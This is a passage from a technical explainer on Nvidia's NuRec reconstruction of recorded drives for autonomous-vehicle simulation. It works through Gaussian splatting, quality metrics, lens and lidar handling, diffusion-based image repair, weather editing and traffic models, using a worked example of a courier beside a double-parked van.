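μ(t) = R(t) μ + p(t).

All the parts of the car move together, and views from different moments add detail to the same model. A developer can also move the car later just by changing R(t) and p(t).

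The courier is harder to model because her legs and arms move relative to her box, so NuRec also lets the ellipsoids in the pedestrian layer shift over time. Since version 26.08, Nvidia's production settings have split a pedestrian's track after five seconds of visibility, presumably so that one model doesn't have to fit every posture in a long clip. In some scenes, NuRec drew both halves of a track at the moment of the split, so a pedestrian could briefly appear twice. Nvidia fixed this in the next version.

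All of this depends on the labels. If the labeller misses a moving cyclist, the cyclist has no track, and the optimiser can only fit those pixels with stationary ellipsoids. This usually leaves a faint smear along the cyclist's path.

Brake lights and traffic lights change colour without moving. A scene with fixed colours would show a traffic light as a blend of red and green, or in whichever state the cameras recorded longest. NuRec therefore lets the colours in these objects vary over time, with abrupt steps for traffic lights. Headlights at night are a different problem, because the patch of light on the road moves with the car while the stored colours are fixed to the road. NVIDIA listed limited night-time quality as a known issue in June and July 2025 and called handling active lights an open research problem. Later release notes no longer list the issue, but they don't describe a solution.

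### How ellipsoids form an image

The ellipsoids take their name from the Gaussian function, the bell curve of statistics. A Gaussian's density is 1 at its centre μ and falls off smoothly with distance. At a point x it is

ρ(x) = exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The covariance matrix Σ sets the size, shape and direction of the ellipsoid. The software builds it from two simpler parts,

Σ = R S Sᵀ Rᵀ,

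where S has three lengths on its diagonal and R is a rotation. A flat patch of road might have lengths of 20, 20 and 1 centimetres. Without rotation, Σ then has 0.04, 0.04 and 0.0001 square metres on its diagonal. If the optimiser changed the entries of Σ directly, it could produce a matrix that describes no ellipsoid at all. Changing R and S avoids this.

Each Gaussian also has an opacity and a colour that varies with the viewing direction, so a car's paint can look brighter from one side. The standard form uses 48 numbers for the colour and another 11 for position, rotation, lengths and opacity. By default, NuRec starts the background with two million Gaussians, which would need about half a gigabyte in this form.

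To colour a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera through that pixel and finds the Gaussians along it. Each one blocks a share α of the light, which is its opacity multiplied by its density where the ray meets it. Suppose a ray misses the centre of a Gaussian by exactly one of its lengths. The density there is exp(−½), or about 0.61, so an opacity of 0.82 gives an α of 0.5. The pixel's colour is

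C = sum over i of cᵢ αᵢ × product over earlier j of (1 − αⱼ),

where i counts the Gaussians from front to back and cᵢ is the colour of each. The product is the share of light that the nearer Gaussians let through.

The ray for a pixel at the edge of the van first passes through two Gaussians of the dark van, then reaches the pale cardboard box in the courier's arms, with bright sky behind it. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white.

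| | α | Share let through by nearer Gaussians | Weight | Brightness | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van, first Gaussian | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Van, second Gaussian | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Courier's box | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Sky behind | | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The pixel comes out at 0.38, a dark grey. This value depends on the order of the three Gaussians. If the box were in front, their weights would be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05, and the pixel would be much brighter.

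### Fitting the scene to the recording

NuRec usually places the first Gaussians at lidar points, so they start in roughly the right places. For the road, it builds a mesh from the lidar points on the ground and places Gaussians at the mesh's vertices. It then renders an image from a recorded camera position, compares it with the real image and adjusts the Gaussians to reduce the difference.

Suppose the real pixel in the example has a brightness of 0.9 because the camera had a clear view of the box. The rendered value of 0.38 is far too low. The first Gaussian has a brightness of 0.2 and everything behind it has a combined brightness of 0.56, so lowering the Gaussian's α by 0.1 raises the pixel's brightness by 0.1 × (0.56 − 0.2) = 0.036. The optimiser calculates this rate of change for every parameter that affects the image, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce the error. After many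 thousands of these steps, the edge of the van no longer covers the box.

The quantity that the optimiser reduces is the loss. Wu, Martinez Esturo and colleagues (2024), in *3DGUT*, the paper on the rendering method that NuRec uses, define it as

L = L₂ + 0.2 × L_SSIM.

L₂ is the squared difference in colour, and L_SSIM penalises differences in local structure. For driving scenes, the loss also includes small penalties for distances that differ from the lidar measurements and for errors in opacity. NuRec adds further terms of its own, including one that keeps the road's Gaussians flat and close to the same height.

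The lidar term is there because a single image can't determine distance. A Gaussian twice as far away and twice as large covers the same pixels. Views from other positions resolve this for much of the scene, but a car on a straight road sees most things from nearly the same direction. *Instant NuRec* (2026), Nvidia's paper on a faster method, reports what happened when the model was trained without distance supervision. The image score fell by only 1 decibel, but the relative error in distance rose from 6.9% to 10.3%. A scene can therefore look almost right from the recorded positions even if the courier is at the wrong distance.

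The number of Gaussians also has to change during the fit. In the original method, the software finds Gaussians for which the loss keeps calling for large changes in position, which suggests that too few Gaussians cover that area. It copies the small ones and splits the large ones. It also deletes any Gaussian in the scene that has become almost transparent. Wu and colleagues do this every 300 steps.

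Since July 2025, NuRec has by default used another strategy, called MCMC after a family of statistical sampling methods. It moves the Gaussians slightly at random to explore more positions in the scene, and it caps their number. It also moves nearly transparent Gaussians to the locations of useful ones instead of deleting them. Two Gaussians in the same place would block too much light, so the software lowers their opacity. If the useful Gaussian had an opacity of 0.75, each of the two gets 0.5, because 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The picture stays nearly the same, and the optimiser can then move the two apart to add detail. The cap makes memory use predictable, which helps when reconstructing thousands of clips.

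### Measuring the images

Three scores are common for comparing a rendered image with a real one. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, comes from the mean squared error (MSE) over all pixels. With brightness between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / MSE),

in decibels, and higher is better. At 30 decibels the typical error is about 3% of the brightness range. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows x and y of the two images:

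SSIM = (2 m_x m_y + a)(2 s_xy + b) / ((m_x² + m_y² + a)(s_x² + s_y² + b)).

Here m is the mean brightness of a window, s² its variance, s_xy the covariance of the two windows, and a and b are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network trained on photographs and measures how much the network's internal responses differ, so lower is better. It tends to penalise blur more than PSNR does.

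On Nvidia's internal recordings, *Instant NuRec* reports a PSNR of 34.38 decibels for NuRec, a typical error of about 2%. That is a good picture overall, but small objects have little effect on the average. If the courier fills 40 by 100 pixels of a 1080p image and differs from the street behind her by 0.2 in brightness, omitting her from the rendered image would lower the PSNR by less than 1 decibel.

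Nvidia has begun to measure details that this average doesn't show. Version 26.08 added scores for road edges and lane markings, and version 26.10 added a PSNR for each object. A more direct check is to run a detector on the rendered images. In the same paper, Nvidia's 3D detector reached a recall of 0.955 and a precision of 0.970 on NuRec's images, so it missed about one reference object in 22. A developer whose test involves one particular courier would want to know whether the detector missed her.

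### Lens distortion and rolling shutters

The original splatting method works only for an ideal pinhole camera, but cars use wide-angle and fisheye lenses, which bend straight lines that a pinhole camera would keep straight. Straightening the images before reconstruction discards much of the picture near the edges, where a pedestrian stepping out from the side first appears.

The trouble comes from the way the method projects an ellipsoid onto the image. It replaces the camera's projection with a straight-line approximation at the Gaussian's centre,

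Σ′ = J W Σ Wᵀ Jᵀ,

where W converts street coordinates to camera coordinates and J holds the slopes of the projection. The approximation gets worse as the lens bends more, and every type of lens needs its own J.

3DGUT instead takes seven sample points from each Gaussian. One is the centre, and the other six lie in pairs along the ellipsoid's three axes, √3 axis lengths from the centre on either side. The software projects each point through the exact camera model and uses the results to calculate the position and spread of the Gaussian's image. With the paper's settings, the position is the average of the six projected outer points.

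Even with a pinhole camera the difference can be visible. Let a camera place a point x metres to the side and z metres ahead at pixel 1000 × x / z from the image centre. A thin Gaussian lies 2 metres to the side and 5 metres ahead and has a length of 1 metre in the direction of z. The straight-line method puts its centre at pixel 400 with a spread of 80 pixels. In the new method, four of the outer points stay close to pixel 400, while the nearest and farthest land at 612 and 297. Their average is 418, and the full formula gives a spread of about 98 pixels. The exact answer is nearly the same. (Most Gaussians in a driving scene are much smaller than this one, so their errors are smaller too.)

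The same idea handles rolling shutters. Many car cameras read out an image row by row while the car is moving. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 45 centimetres during a 30-millisecond readout, enough to make a nearby lamp post lean in a side camera's image. 3DGUT can project each sample point from the camera's position when it recorded the row where that point appears.

The renderer uses the sample points only to determine which Gaussians can affect which pixels. It then calculates each α in 3D, along the pixel's actual ray, so an error in the projected outline doesn't change the density.

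Wu and colleagues compared the methods on nine ordinary indoor and outdoor scenes, using pinhole images. The speeds are for one RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation graphics processor.

| Method | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zip-NeRF (radiance field) | 28.54 | 0.828 | 0.219 | 0.2 |
| Original Gaussian splatting | 27.26 | 0.803 | 0.240 | 347 |
| 3DGRT (Gaussians with ray tracing) | 27.20 | 0.818 | 0.248 | 52 |
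| 3DGUT | 27.26 | 0.810 | 0.218 | 265 |
| 3DGUT, sorted for each ray | 27.26 | 0.812 | 0.215 | 200 |

On these images, 3DGUT matches the original method's PSNR at about three quarters of its speed. It is five times as fast as 3DGRT, Nvidia's earlier method for distorted lenses. The method in the last row sorts the Gaussians separately for each ray rather than once for each block of pixels. This stops surfaces from suddenly changing colour as the camera moves, and it lets developers trace reflections in the same scene.

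The advantage shows with difficult lenses. On six indoor scenes filmed with a fisheye camera, 3DGUT reached 29.11 decibels with 380,000 Gaussians, while a method designed for fisheye lenses reached 28.15 decibels with 1.07 million.

There is less evidence from driving. On nine recordings from Waymo's public dataset, 3DGUT scored 30.16 decibels and 3DGRT 29.99. The researchers chose scenes with no moving objects, so the comparison covers the camera model but not the tracks and layers that a courier would need. They also acknowledge that seven points can't describe the image of a Gaussian well under very strong distortion, and that the method still renders overlapping Gaussians inaccurately.

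### Lidar and radar

NuRec can fit one set of Gaussians to both the images and the lidar data. For lidar, it casts rays in the real sensor's pattern and calculates a distance and an intensity for each. Li Auto reports in NVIDIA's guide that using one set for both lowered its reconstruction costs by about half. Doing so can slightly reduce the quality of the original camera views, because pixels and lidar points never line up perfectly.

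A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in 50 milliseconds, so a camera and a lidar that measure 50 milliseconds apart record it in different places. NuRec therefore positions the car separately for each sensor's timestamp. The guide shows that a fast vehicle breaks into pieces without this correction.

Soft ellipsoids also cause a fault that a real lidar would not have in the same form. Suppose the ray in the earlier example meets the van's Gaussians at 10.0 and 10.2 metres and a wall at 30 metres, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2. A weighted average gives 14.3 metres, a point in empty air. One NuRec filter removes rays whose Gaussians lie at very different distances, another removes rays with a total opacity below 0.8, and a third removes rays that the real sensor would probably have lost, since dark or shiny surfaces often return no signal. The filters' thresholds are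 adjustable, so two developers with the same scene can give a driving model different lidar points.

*Instant NuRec* reports how closely NuRec's lidar points match the real ones. On average, each NuRec point was 0.080 from the nearest real point, and each real point was 0.124 from the nearest NuRec point, presumably in metres. Some of that distance is the gap between neighbouring lidar points, but 8 to 12 centimetres is about as much as the ten centimetres between a car and a courier's elbow. Lidar scenes of this accuracy are better suited to testing whether the car detects the courier than to judging a very close pass.

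The guide also says that developers can define a new camera but can render only the lidar used in the recording. A carmaker changing lidar suppliers therefore can't use its old recordings to preview the new sensor. Version 26.09 added a way to reconstruct lidar data without a model of a spinning sensor, which should help with other lidar designs, though Nvidia lists several restrictions.

NuRec doesn't simulate radar. NCore can store radar detections, including their direction, distance and speed towards or away from the car, but NuRec's interface only accepts requests for camera images and lidar points. NVIDIA describes the output as synthetic camera and lidar data on the software's download page, and announces no radar renderer in the release notes up to October 2026.

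Radar would be harder to add than another output option. Radio waves reflect strongly from metal, bounce under and between vehicles, and return a Doppler shift that depends on speed, and Gaussians fitted to visible colours contain little of that information. *NeuRadar* (2025) proposed a baseline and a set of measures for simulating automotive radar points with radiance fields. For now, a company whose driving software uses radar has to get those signals from another simulator, replay the recorded ones, or test without them. Replay works only while the simulated car stays close to the recorded path. Alpamayo models don't have this problem because they take camera images as input.

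### Hardware and run times

Nvidia's *Hardware Setup and Requirements* requires a Linux computer with an Nvidia graphics processor that has more than 24 gigabytes of memory, and recommends more than 48. The supported processors include workstation and data-centre models, but not ordinary gaming cards.

Reconstruction has become much faster. In a post on speeding up the software, NVIDIA wrote that even short recordings had taken from one to several hours to reconstruct, and set a long-term goal of reconstructing a 30-second recording in 30 seconds. One function launched many tiny calculations one after another, and combining them into one made the function almost 50 times faster. The guide with Li Auto now gives 3.33 reconstructions an hour, or 18 minutes each, for a benchmark clip with six cameras on one RTX 6000 Pro. *Instant NuRec* gives about 75 minutes for a scene. The two documents probably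 used different clips, settings or processors, so developers can expect the time to depend on the recording.

Nvidia reconstructs 4,000 scenes a day for its own work, according to the guide. At 18 minutes each, that would take 50 processors running around the clock. Splitting one scene across eight processors makes reconstruction only four to five times faster, so when many scenes are waiting, it's more efficient to give each processor its own scene.

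The fastest option, Instant NuRec, skips most of the fitting. It is a neural network that Nvidia trained on about 40,000 clips to predict the Gaussians directly from the images. It takes about 1.5 seconds per scene, but PSNR drops from 34.38 to 29.93 decibels and the detector's recall from 0.955 to 0.940. In a test with 140 scenes, five versions of driving models ranked in the same order in the quick scenes as in the full ones. That supports using the quick scenes to choose between models, but it doesn't show that either kind of scene matches the real road, since both came from the same recordings and ran in the same simulator.

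Instant NuRec is weakest on people. It describes a moving object's path with three points joined by straight lines, which the researchers acknowledge can't capture how a pedestrian's limbs move within a second. For the courier scene, a developer would do better to use Instant NuRec's result as a starting point for the full fit. NVIDIA's *Reconstruct an AV Scene with NuRec* recommends this for all driving scenes because it shortens the fitting and fills in areas the lidar didn't reach.

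### Exporting and rendering the scene

The finished scene is a USDZ file, an archive format for 3D scenes. It contains the fitted Gaussians, the tracks of the other road users, the recorded path of the car and a map of the drivable road. NuRec can also export the ground as a solid surface, which a physics simulation needs because the Gaussians are semi-transparent ellipsoids that can't support a wheel.

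The simulator then requests images from NuRec while a test runs. NVIDIA's *Get Started with NuRec* lists AlpaSim and CARLA, another open driving simulator, as ready to do this, and companies can connect their own simulators. Each request specifies a camera, its position at the start and end of the exposure, the time, and any changes to the other road users. The guide gives a speed of 100 images a second at 1080p. If that counts individual camera images, rendering for six cameras at 10 images a second each would run somewhat faster than real time, excluding the time needed to run the driving model.

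The October release notes describe two faults in this interface that could spoil a test without warning. If a simulator sends an invalid camera position, NuRec returns a badly smeared image and reports success. NVIDIA planned a fix for version 26.11.

The other fault affects anyone who changes the traffic. NuRec treats the list of road users in a request as complete, so it leaves out anyone not listed. If a developer wants the courier to step out earlier and sends only her new position, the image will show the courier but not the cyclist, and NuRec will again report success. The driving model could then pull out safely into a lane where the cyclist should have been.

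## Changing viewpoints, traffic and weather in a reconstructed scene

A NuRec scene is most reliable along the path that the recording car drove, because the software could compare its images with real ones only there. In a closed-loop test, the driving model may choose another path. If it pulls out around the double-parked van instead of waiting as the human driver did, the simulator must render the van's left side, the kerb in front of it and the far side of the courier, and the car's cameras may not have recorded any of these.

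### Why images get worse to the side

The optimiser had no data to fit for surfaces that no sensor captured, so the rendered image shows a hole, a blur or a few stray Gaussians there.

The reconstruction may also put surfaces that the cameras did see at the wrong distance, and moving the viewpoint sideways exposes the error. Suppose the back of the van is 10 metres straight ahead, but the reconstruction has it at 11 metres. The simple camera from earlier, which places a point at pixel 1000 × x / z, shows both at pixel 0 from the recorded position, so the error is invisible. From 1 metre to the side, the real van would be at pixel 100 and the reconstructed one at pixel 91. From 3 metres, they would be at pixels 300 and 273. The error in the image grows in proportion to the sideways shift.

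Lidar limits such errors in the areas it covers, but optimisation can still produce incorrect geometry with colours that look right only from the recorded side. To counter this, Li Auto projects lidar points and recorded images into viewpoints beside the recorded path and trains on the results, according to the guide it wrote with NVIDIA.

Braking is much easier to simulate than steering, since a car that slows down still passes through recorded positions. Ni, Du and colleagues (2025) write in *Para-Lane* that simulators have mostly been shown to work for changes of speed and that their tests of steering are less convincing.

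### Measurements up to three metres and one lane over

Ni and colleagues collected real images for such a comparison by driving 25 stretches of road three times each, once in each of three parallel lanes. They reconstructed each street from one lane's images and compared the rendered views of the other lanes with the photographs taken there. The original Gaussian splatting method reached a PSNR of 22.99 decibels in the lane used for reconstruction, 17.05 one lane over and 16.26 two lanes over. This means the typical brightness error doubled from 7% to 14% with the first lane change, then rose only to 15% with the second.

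The first lane change probably looks worse than it was. The passes took place at different times, so the light and even the water stains on the road had changed, and this lowers the score for any lane but the original. Recording on both sides helped. With the same number of training images, split between the two outer lanes, the middle lane scored 18.74. (The researchers masked out moving objects, so these figures cover the street but not a courier.)

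Most researchers have no photographs from the shifted position and use indirect scores. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Driving View Synthesis on Free-form Trajectories with Generative Prior*, rendered 18 Waymo sequences from positions 1, 2 and 3 metres to the side and ran perception networks on the images. Lane IoU is the area where detected and reference lanes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Average precision combines missed vehicles and false detections into a score from 0 to 1. The third score, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID, compares two collections of images. A network converts each image into a list of features, and

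FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where m is the average of the features in each collection and C their covariance. A low FID means that the images look realistic as a group, but not that any of them is correct.

The table gives the results for Street Gaussians, an academic method that, like NuRec, stores vehicles separately from the street.

| Sideways shift | Lane IoU | Vehicle average precision | FID |
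|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.267 | 0.592 | 51.9 |
| 2 m | 0.212 | 0.585 | 70.7 |
| 3 m | 0.172 | 0.570 | 93.0 |

Between 1 and 3 metres, the lane score fell by 36% and the vehicle score by only 4%. A slightly blurred car is still recognisable, but small errors in the road surface break up thin markings. This is a problem for testing lane changes, where the markings matter most. The lane score for PVG, another method in the same test, fell from 0.108 to 0.017, so one method's results are a poor guide to another's.

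Other comparisons also found that image quality falls as the camera moves away from the recorded path. *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark* (2024) found a clear drop for every method, with PSNR below 15 decibels when the camera both moved and turned. In *WildCity* (2026), the images from every method became visibly worse at 1, 3 and 5 metres from the recorded path. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) reported a rapid decline too, and linked poor image scores to larger differences between a detector's results on simulated and real images.

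None of these tests included NuRec. The guide with Li Auto shows NuRec images from a viewpoint 3 metres to the left, with and without NuRec's special treatment of the road. The treatment visibly improves the images, but the guide gives no scores. A buyer who wants to test lane changes should ask for them.

### Difix and Fixer repair the images

Nvidia corrects faults in rendered images with a diffusion model, a network that has learned what images look like by removing noise from them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Difix3D+* that these faults resemble a moderate amount of such noise, and adapted a model that removes it in one step.

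The Difix model receives the faulty image from the new position and the closest recorded image. It compresses both, uses the recorded one as a guide to objects, colours and textures, and returns a cleaned version of the faulty one. The result depends heavily on the assumed noise level, which is set on a scale up to 1,000. The researchers chose 200 because at 600 the model removed the faults but also changed the scene, and at 10 it left most of the faults.

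Difix learns from pairs of faulty and clean images of the same view. Cars drive in nearly straight lines, so recordings contain few such pairs, and the researchers had to make them. One method was to reconstruct a drive, render it from a path 1 to 6 metres to the side, build a second reconstruction from those images and render the second reconstruction from the original path. Each resulting image contains the errors of both reconstructions and can be paired with a real photograph of the same view.

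During reconstruction, the software moves the camera slightly off the path, renders an image, repairs it with Difix and adds it to the training images. It repeats this every 1,500 steps, moving the camera farther out each time. The repairs become part of the 3D scene, so they stay mostly consistent from frame to frame. Difix can also clean each finished image at the rendering stage, taking 76 milliseconds per image on an A100, a data-centre processor.

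The researchers tested both on 20 drives by a car with three cameras. They reconstructed each scene from the centre camera and compared the results with images from the other two.

| | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiance field without repair | 19.95 | 0.530 | 91.4 |
| Difix during reconstruction | 21.52 | 0.427 | 77.8 |
| Difix during reconstruction and rendering | 21.75 | 0.402 | 73.1 |

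Most of the gain came from repairs during reconstruction. These cameras were all on the same car, though, so the test doesn't cover a lane change. *SymDrive* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests that case with a 3-metre shift on eight Waymo scenes. Compared with Street Gaussians, Difix3D+ raised an overlap score for vehicles from 0.498 to 0.578 and cut FID from 130.8 to 84.1. These FID values aren't comparable with those of Yang and colleagues because the scenes differ. SymDrive's own method works outwards from the real image in half-metre steps, using each repaired image to guide the next, and reached an overlap score of 0.582 and an FID of 74.8.

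Yang and colleagues use the diffusion model to redraw only the doubtful areas of the rendered image. Their software finds these areas by projecting the recorded image into the new position and marking where the two images disagree. At 3 metres this raised the lane IoU from 0.172 to 0.270, but the vehicle score stayed at 0.57.

Fixer is Nvidia's product version of Difix. Nvidia's 2025 post *Accelerating AV Simulation with Neural Reconstruction and World Foundation Models* describes it as a model that has extra training on driving data and that developers can run during reconstruction or rendering.

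### Harmonizer also corrects light and shadow

*DiffusionHarmonizer* (Zhang, Tóthová and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model that runs at the rendering stage. Harmonizer receives the current image and up to four of its own earlier outputs, and returns an image with fewer faults and more consistent colours, lighting and shadows. The earlier outputs reduce flicker, but they may also carry an invented detail from one frame to the next, so a steady video is not necessarily accurate.

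Producing one image of 1024 × 576 pixels takes 212 milliseconds on an H100, a faster data-centre processor. Six cameras at 10 images a second each require 60 images a second, which takes about 13 H100s in real time. Most tests can run more slowly, but they need the same total amount of computing.

On 13 of Nvidia's own scenes, with the path shifted by 2 metres, Harmonizer had a better FID than the best of three general editing models (120.2 against 129.9). In a separate study of overall quality, human judges preferred its images to those of the closest competitor 84% of the time. Neither comparison includes the unrepaired images, so the results show that Harmonizer is better than other editors, but not that it improves the images.

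Drawing on production experience, Nvidia writes in its guide with Li Auto that Harmonizer makes images look clearly better but usually worsens scores for image quality and downstream tasks. One likely reason is that the customer's cameras differ from those in Harmonizer's training data. Nvidia recommends further training on at least 3,000 image pairs from the customer's cameras and reports, without giving figures, that this can solve the problem.

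### A plausible repair can still be wrong

*Difix3D+* shows that rendered images can become much more realistic with little gain in accuracy. On a set of everyday scenes unrelated to driving, using Difix only at the rendering stage improved FID, a measure of realism, from 134.7 to 49.9, but raised PSNR, which measures pixel-by-pixel accuracy, only from 17.29 to 17.40 decibels.

A diffusion model fills a gap with what usually appears in similar places. If a child was standing on the hidden strip of kerb in front of the van, the model will most likely draw an empty kerb. It may also erase traces of real objects, such as the faint smear that an unlabelled cyclist leaves in the reconstruction.

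How much this matters depends on the test. An invented kerb is good enough for testing the car on a realistic street with a van and a courier, because such a kerb could exist, but not for finding out whether the car would have hit someone in a particular incident.

In both cases, the images must agree with the simulator's list of road users. If the repair turns a blur into something like a pedestrian and the driving model brakes, the scoring program records a needless stop because it has no pedestrian at that spot. The repair models change only camera images, so a car with lidar may also receive points that contradict the repaired picture. Developers can guard against some of these problems by running a detector before and after the repair and by marking pixels that no recorded camera covered. A result that depends on many such pixels near the hazard is not very reliable.

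### Moving an object to another scene

Turning a recorded car around exposes unseen surfaces, just as moving the camera does. Nvidia's Asset Harvester generates the missing sides (Cao, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Asset Harvester*). It follows the object's 3D box through a recording and crops the object from the images that show it. It discards crops that are blurred or obstructed by another object, and keeps a few from angles as different as possible. A diffusion model then generates 16 views from evenly spaced angles around the object, and a second network converts them into Gaussians. From a single crop, this takes about six seconds on an H100.

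For 2,206 objects, the researchers held back a real view and compared it with the generated object. Asset Harvester scored 22.2 decibels, against 20.7 for the best competing method. It did better on ordinary cars (22.7) than on pedestrians (21.7) or on cyclists and other riders (19.8, from only 41 examples). This test covers only sides that a camera saw. For another 1,510 objects without a spare view, GPT-5.2 judged which version looked more like the source image, and it preferred Asset Harvester's to its closest competitor's 60% of the time. That comparison measures resemblance to the visible side. The far side of a van is usually easy to guess, but a camera facing a courier can miss a rucksack on her back.

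People in the scene also have to move, so the researchers used an image editor to redraw a pedestrian standing with arms held away from the body, built a 3D figure from that picture, gave it a skeleton and animated it with generated motion. Redrawing the courier this way would presumably remove the box she was carrying, so a developer who needs a person with a large box should check that it is still there.

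To insert the object, the developer adds it to the scene file and specifies its class, size and path, or lets it replace a recorded road user. The object keeps the lighting of the street where it was filmed, so a car recorded at noon looks too bright in a scene set at dusk. It also casts no shadow. Nvidia advises developers to switch off NuRec's learned colour correction in such cases and to run Harmonizer on the images.

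The researchers trained Harmonizer to handle shadows partly by using artificial scenes that they had rendered with and without them. They also removed road users from reconstructed drives and reinserted them without shadows, using the original video as the correct answer. On test videos with known shadows, Harmonizer scored 26.3 decibels, and the next-best editor scored 16.5.

Difix is poorly suited to inserted objects. When Liu and colleagues applied it to scenes with inserted cars, FID worsened from 41.3 to 53.6 because Difix tended to brighten the background and darken the cars.

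### Changing weather, light and content with Cosmos

Cosmos Transfer, the Cosmos model for altering scenes, generates a new version of a video from a text prompt and sensor data. Nvidia's 2025 post shows a single NuRec replay in snow, in evening light, with sunset glare and with ivy on the buildings. The sensor data can also come from a simulation. In one example, software from the test-tool company Foretellix moves the objects, CARLA supplies the physics and Cosmos turns the result into realistic video. When the post was published, Nvidia's open dataset included 40,000 Cosmos clips.

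The sensor data keeps the new video close to the old scene but doesn't guarantee a match. Developers want a match so that they can reuse the labels, such as the box around the courier or the colour of the traffic light. They can check by extracting edges, distances and object boxes from the new video and comparing them with the originals. Suppose the courier's box was 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a detector finds it 10 pixels farther left in the snowy version. The overlap is 30 × 100 pixels and the combined area is 50 × 100, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6. A developer could reject every clip with an IoU below a chosen value. The post doesn't describe such a check or how often the output departs from its labels.

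An automatic check also cannot distinguish a faulty clip from a difficult one. If the detector misses the courier in the snow, Cosmos may have left her out, which makes the clip useless. Or it may have drawn her correctly in snow that makes her hard to see, which is the test the developer wanted. Rejecting every clip with a missed detection would remove the most valuable ones, so a person has to look at them.

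Some labels become wrong even when the geometry is perfect. For example, snow can cover labelled lane markings. Cosmos changes only the image, so unless the developer also changes the simulator's settings, tyres grip the snowy road as if it were dry and other drivers keep their dry-road speeds.

Closed-loop tests are also difficult because a generated video shows only one path. If the driving model steers elsewhere, Cosmos has to generate new images at every step. Zhang and colleagues consider video models too computationally demanding for this on a single H100. The one they timed took 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for Harmonizer. They didn't time Cosmos Transfer, but at such speeds video models are better suited to producing training data.

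### Three ways to move the other road users

The simplest method is to replay the recording, with every other road user moving exactly as before. This works until the ego vehicle does something that would have changed their behaviour.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second with a second car 15 metres behind it. A third car cuts in from the next lane at a steady 16 metres per second and crosses the line after two seconds, 8 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. In the recording, the human driver then brakes at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds, and the car behind does the same one second later. In the simulation, the driving model detects the third car's indicator and brakes just as hard, but two seconds earlier. The other two cars still move as they did in the recording.

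| Time | Gap to the car behind, recorded | Gap to the car behind, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15 m | 15 m |
| 2 s | 15 m | 9 m |
| 3 s | 13.5 m | 3 m |
| 4 s | 10.5 m | −1.5 m |

After about 3.6 seconds, the replayed car drives into the back of the ego vehicle. The replay had already become unrealistic about one second in, when a real driver would have seen the brake lights and braked. The developer could ignore all rear-end collisions, but that would also miss a model that brakes too abruptly for anyone behind it to stop.

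The cut-in is now harmless. The human driver was 8 metres behind the car ahead and closing at 4 metres per second, whereas the driving model is 14 metres behind and the gap is growing. The model may deserve credit for reading the indicator, but braking for a shadow would have made the test just as easy.

A slower ego vehicle may also still be in the scene when the recording ends. Nvidia advises continuing to request images for a fixed valid time and supplying the positions of moving objects separately. Because NuRec ties the colours of traffic lights to the recording time, a light would presumably stay the same colour from then on.

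The second method gives the other cars rules. Li Auto uses the Intelligent Driver Model, which calculates a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead and the speed difference Δv:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

s* = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2√(ab)).

Here v₀ is the driver's preferred speed, s₀ the smallest gap, T the preferred time gap, a the strongest normal acceleration and b a comfortable braking rate. In this example, v₀ is 25 metres per second, s₀ is 2 metres, T is 0.6 seconds, and a and b are both 2 metres per second squared. Half a second after the driving model starts to brake, the car behind is 14.6 metres away and 1.5 metres per second faster. The desired gap s* is 2 + 12 + 7.5 = 21.5 metres, so the rule makes the car behind brake at a little over 3 metres per second squared. It avoids a collision and ends up following at about 11 metres.

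But the simulated driver reacts instantly, is never distracted and considers only the car ahead. An erratic driving model can therefore look safe because the traffic around it always responds perfectly.

The third method uses a neural network trained on recorded traffic to imitate how road users respond to one another. The developer can run the same situation several times with different reactions. For example, the driver behind might brake late or change lanes, or the one cutting in might give up. However, recorded traffic is mostly uneventful, so the training data contains few near-collisions, which matter most in testing. When a crash occurs, someone has to work out whether the driving model or the traffic model caused it. Nvidia's post names ITRA, a behaviour model from the company Inverted AI, but gives no measurements of its realism.

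| Method | Response to the ego vehicle | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | none | drives into a car that has slowed down |
| Rules | speeds up or slows down in its lane | is too attentive and predictable |
| Learned behaviour | can also change lanes or give way | behaves unrealistically in rare situations |

Li Auto uses replay for standard tests because the results are repeatable, and uses the other two methods mainly for complex interactions and rare events such as cut-ins and emergency braking. It can also let the ego vehicle follow the recorded path until a chosen moment, then hand control to the driving model. This is a sensible compromise because the images have less time to degrade and the replayed traffic has less time to become implausible.

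Cars that react may also be shown with the wrong brake lights. A NuRec request gives a recorded road user's identity and positions but has no field for its lights, so the brake lights presumably follow the recording. If a rule makes a car brake earlier than it did in the recording, its brake lights would be off.

### From thousands of corner cases to millions of combinations

In its September post, Nvidia claims that developers can turn thousands of recorded corner cases into millions of combinations, which is arithmetically plausible. Five behaviours, five traffic patterns, five kinds of weather, four times of day and two camera conditions make 1,000 versions of each case, so 2,000 cases become two million. Nvidia doesn't explain in the post how it counts combinations, or how many remain after faulty and impossible ones, such as dense fog with sharp sunset glare, are removed.

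The combinations aren't independent samples of the road. The van scene showed this for versions of a single street, but versions of different streets are also related, because all the snow comes from Cosmos. A driving model that mishandles some peculiarity of that snow could fail 400,000 of the two million tests because of a single fault. If the model passes those tests instead, the results are just as closely related, and it may still fail in real snow.

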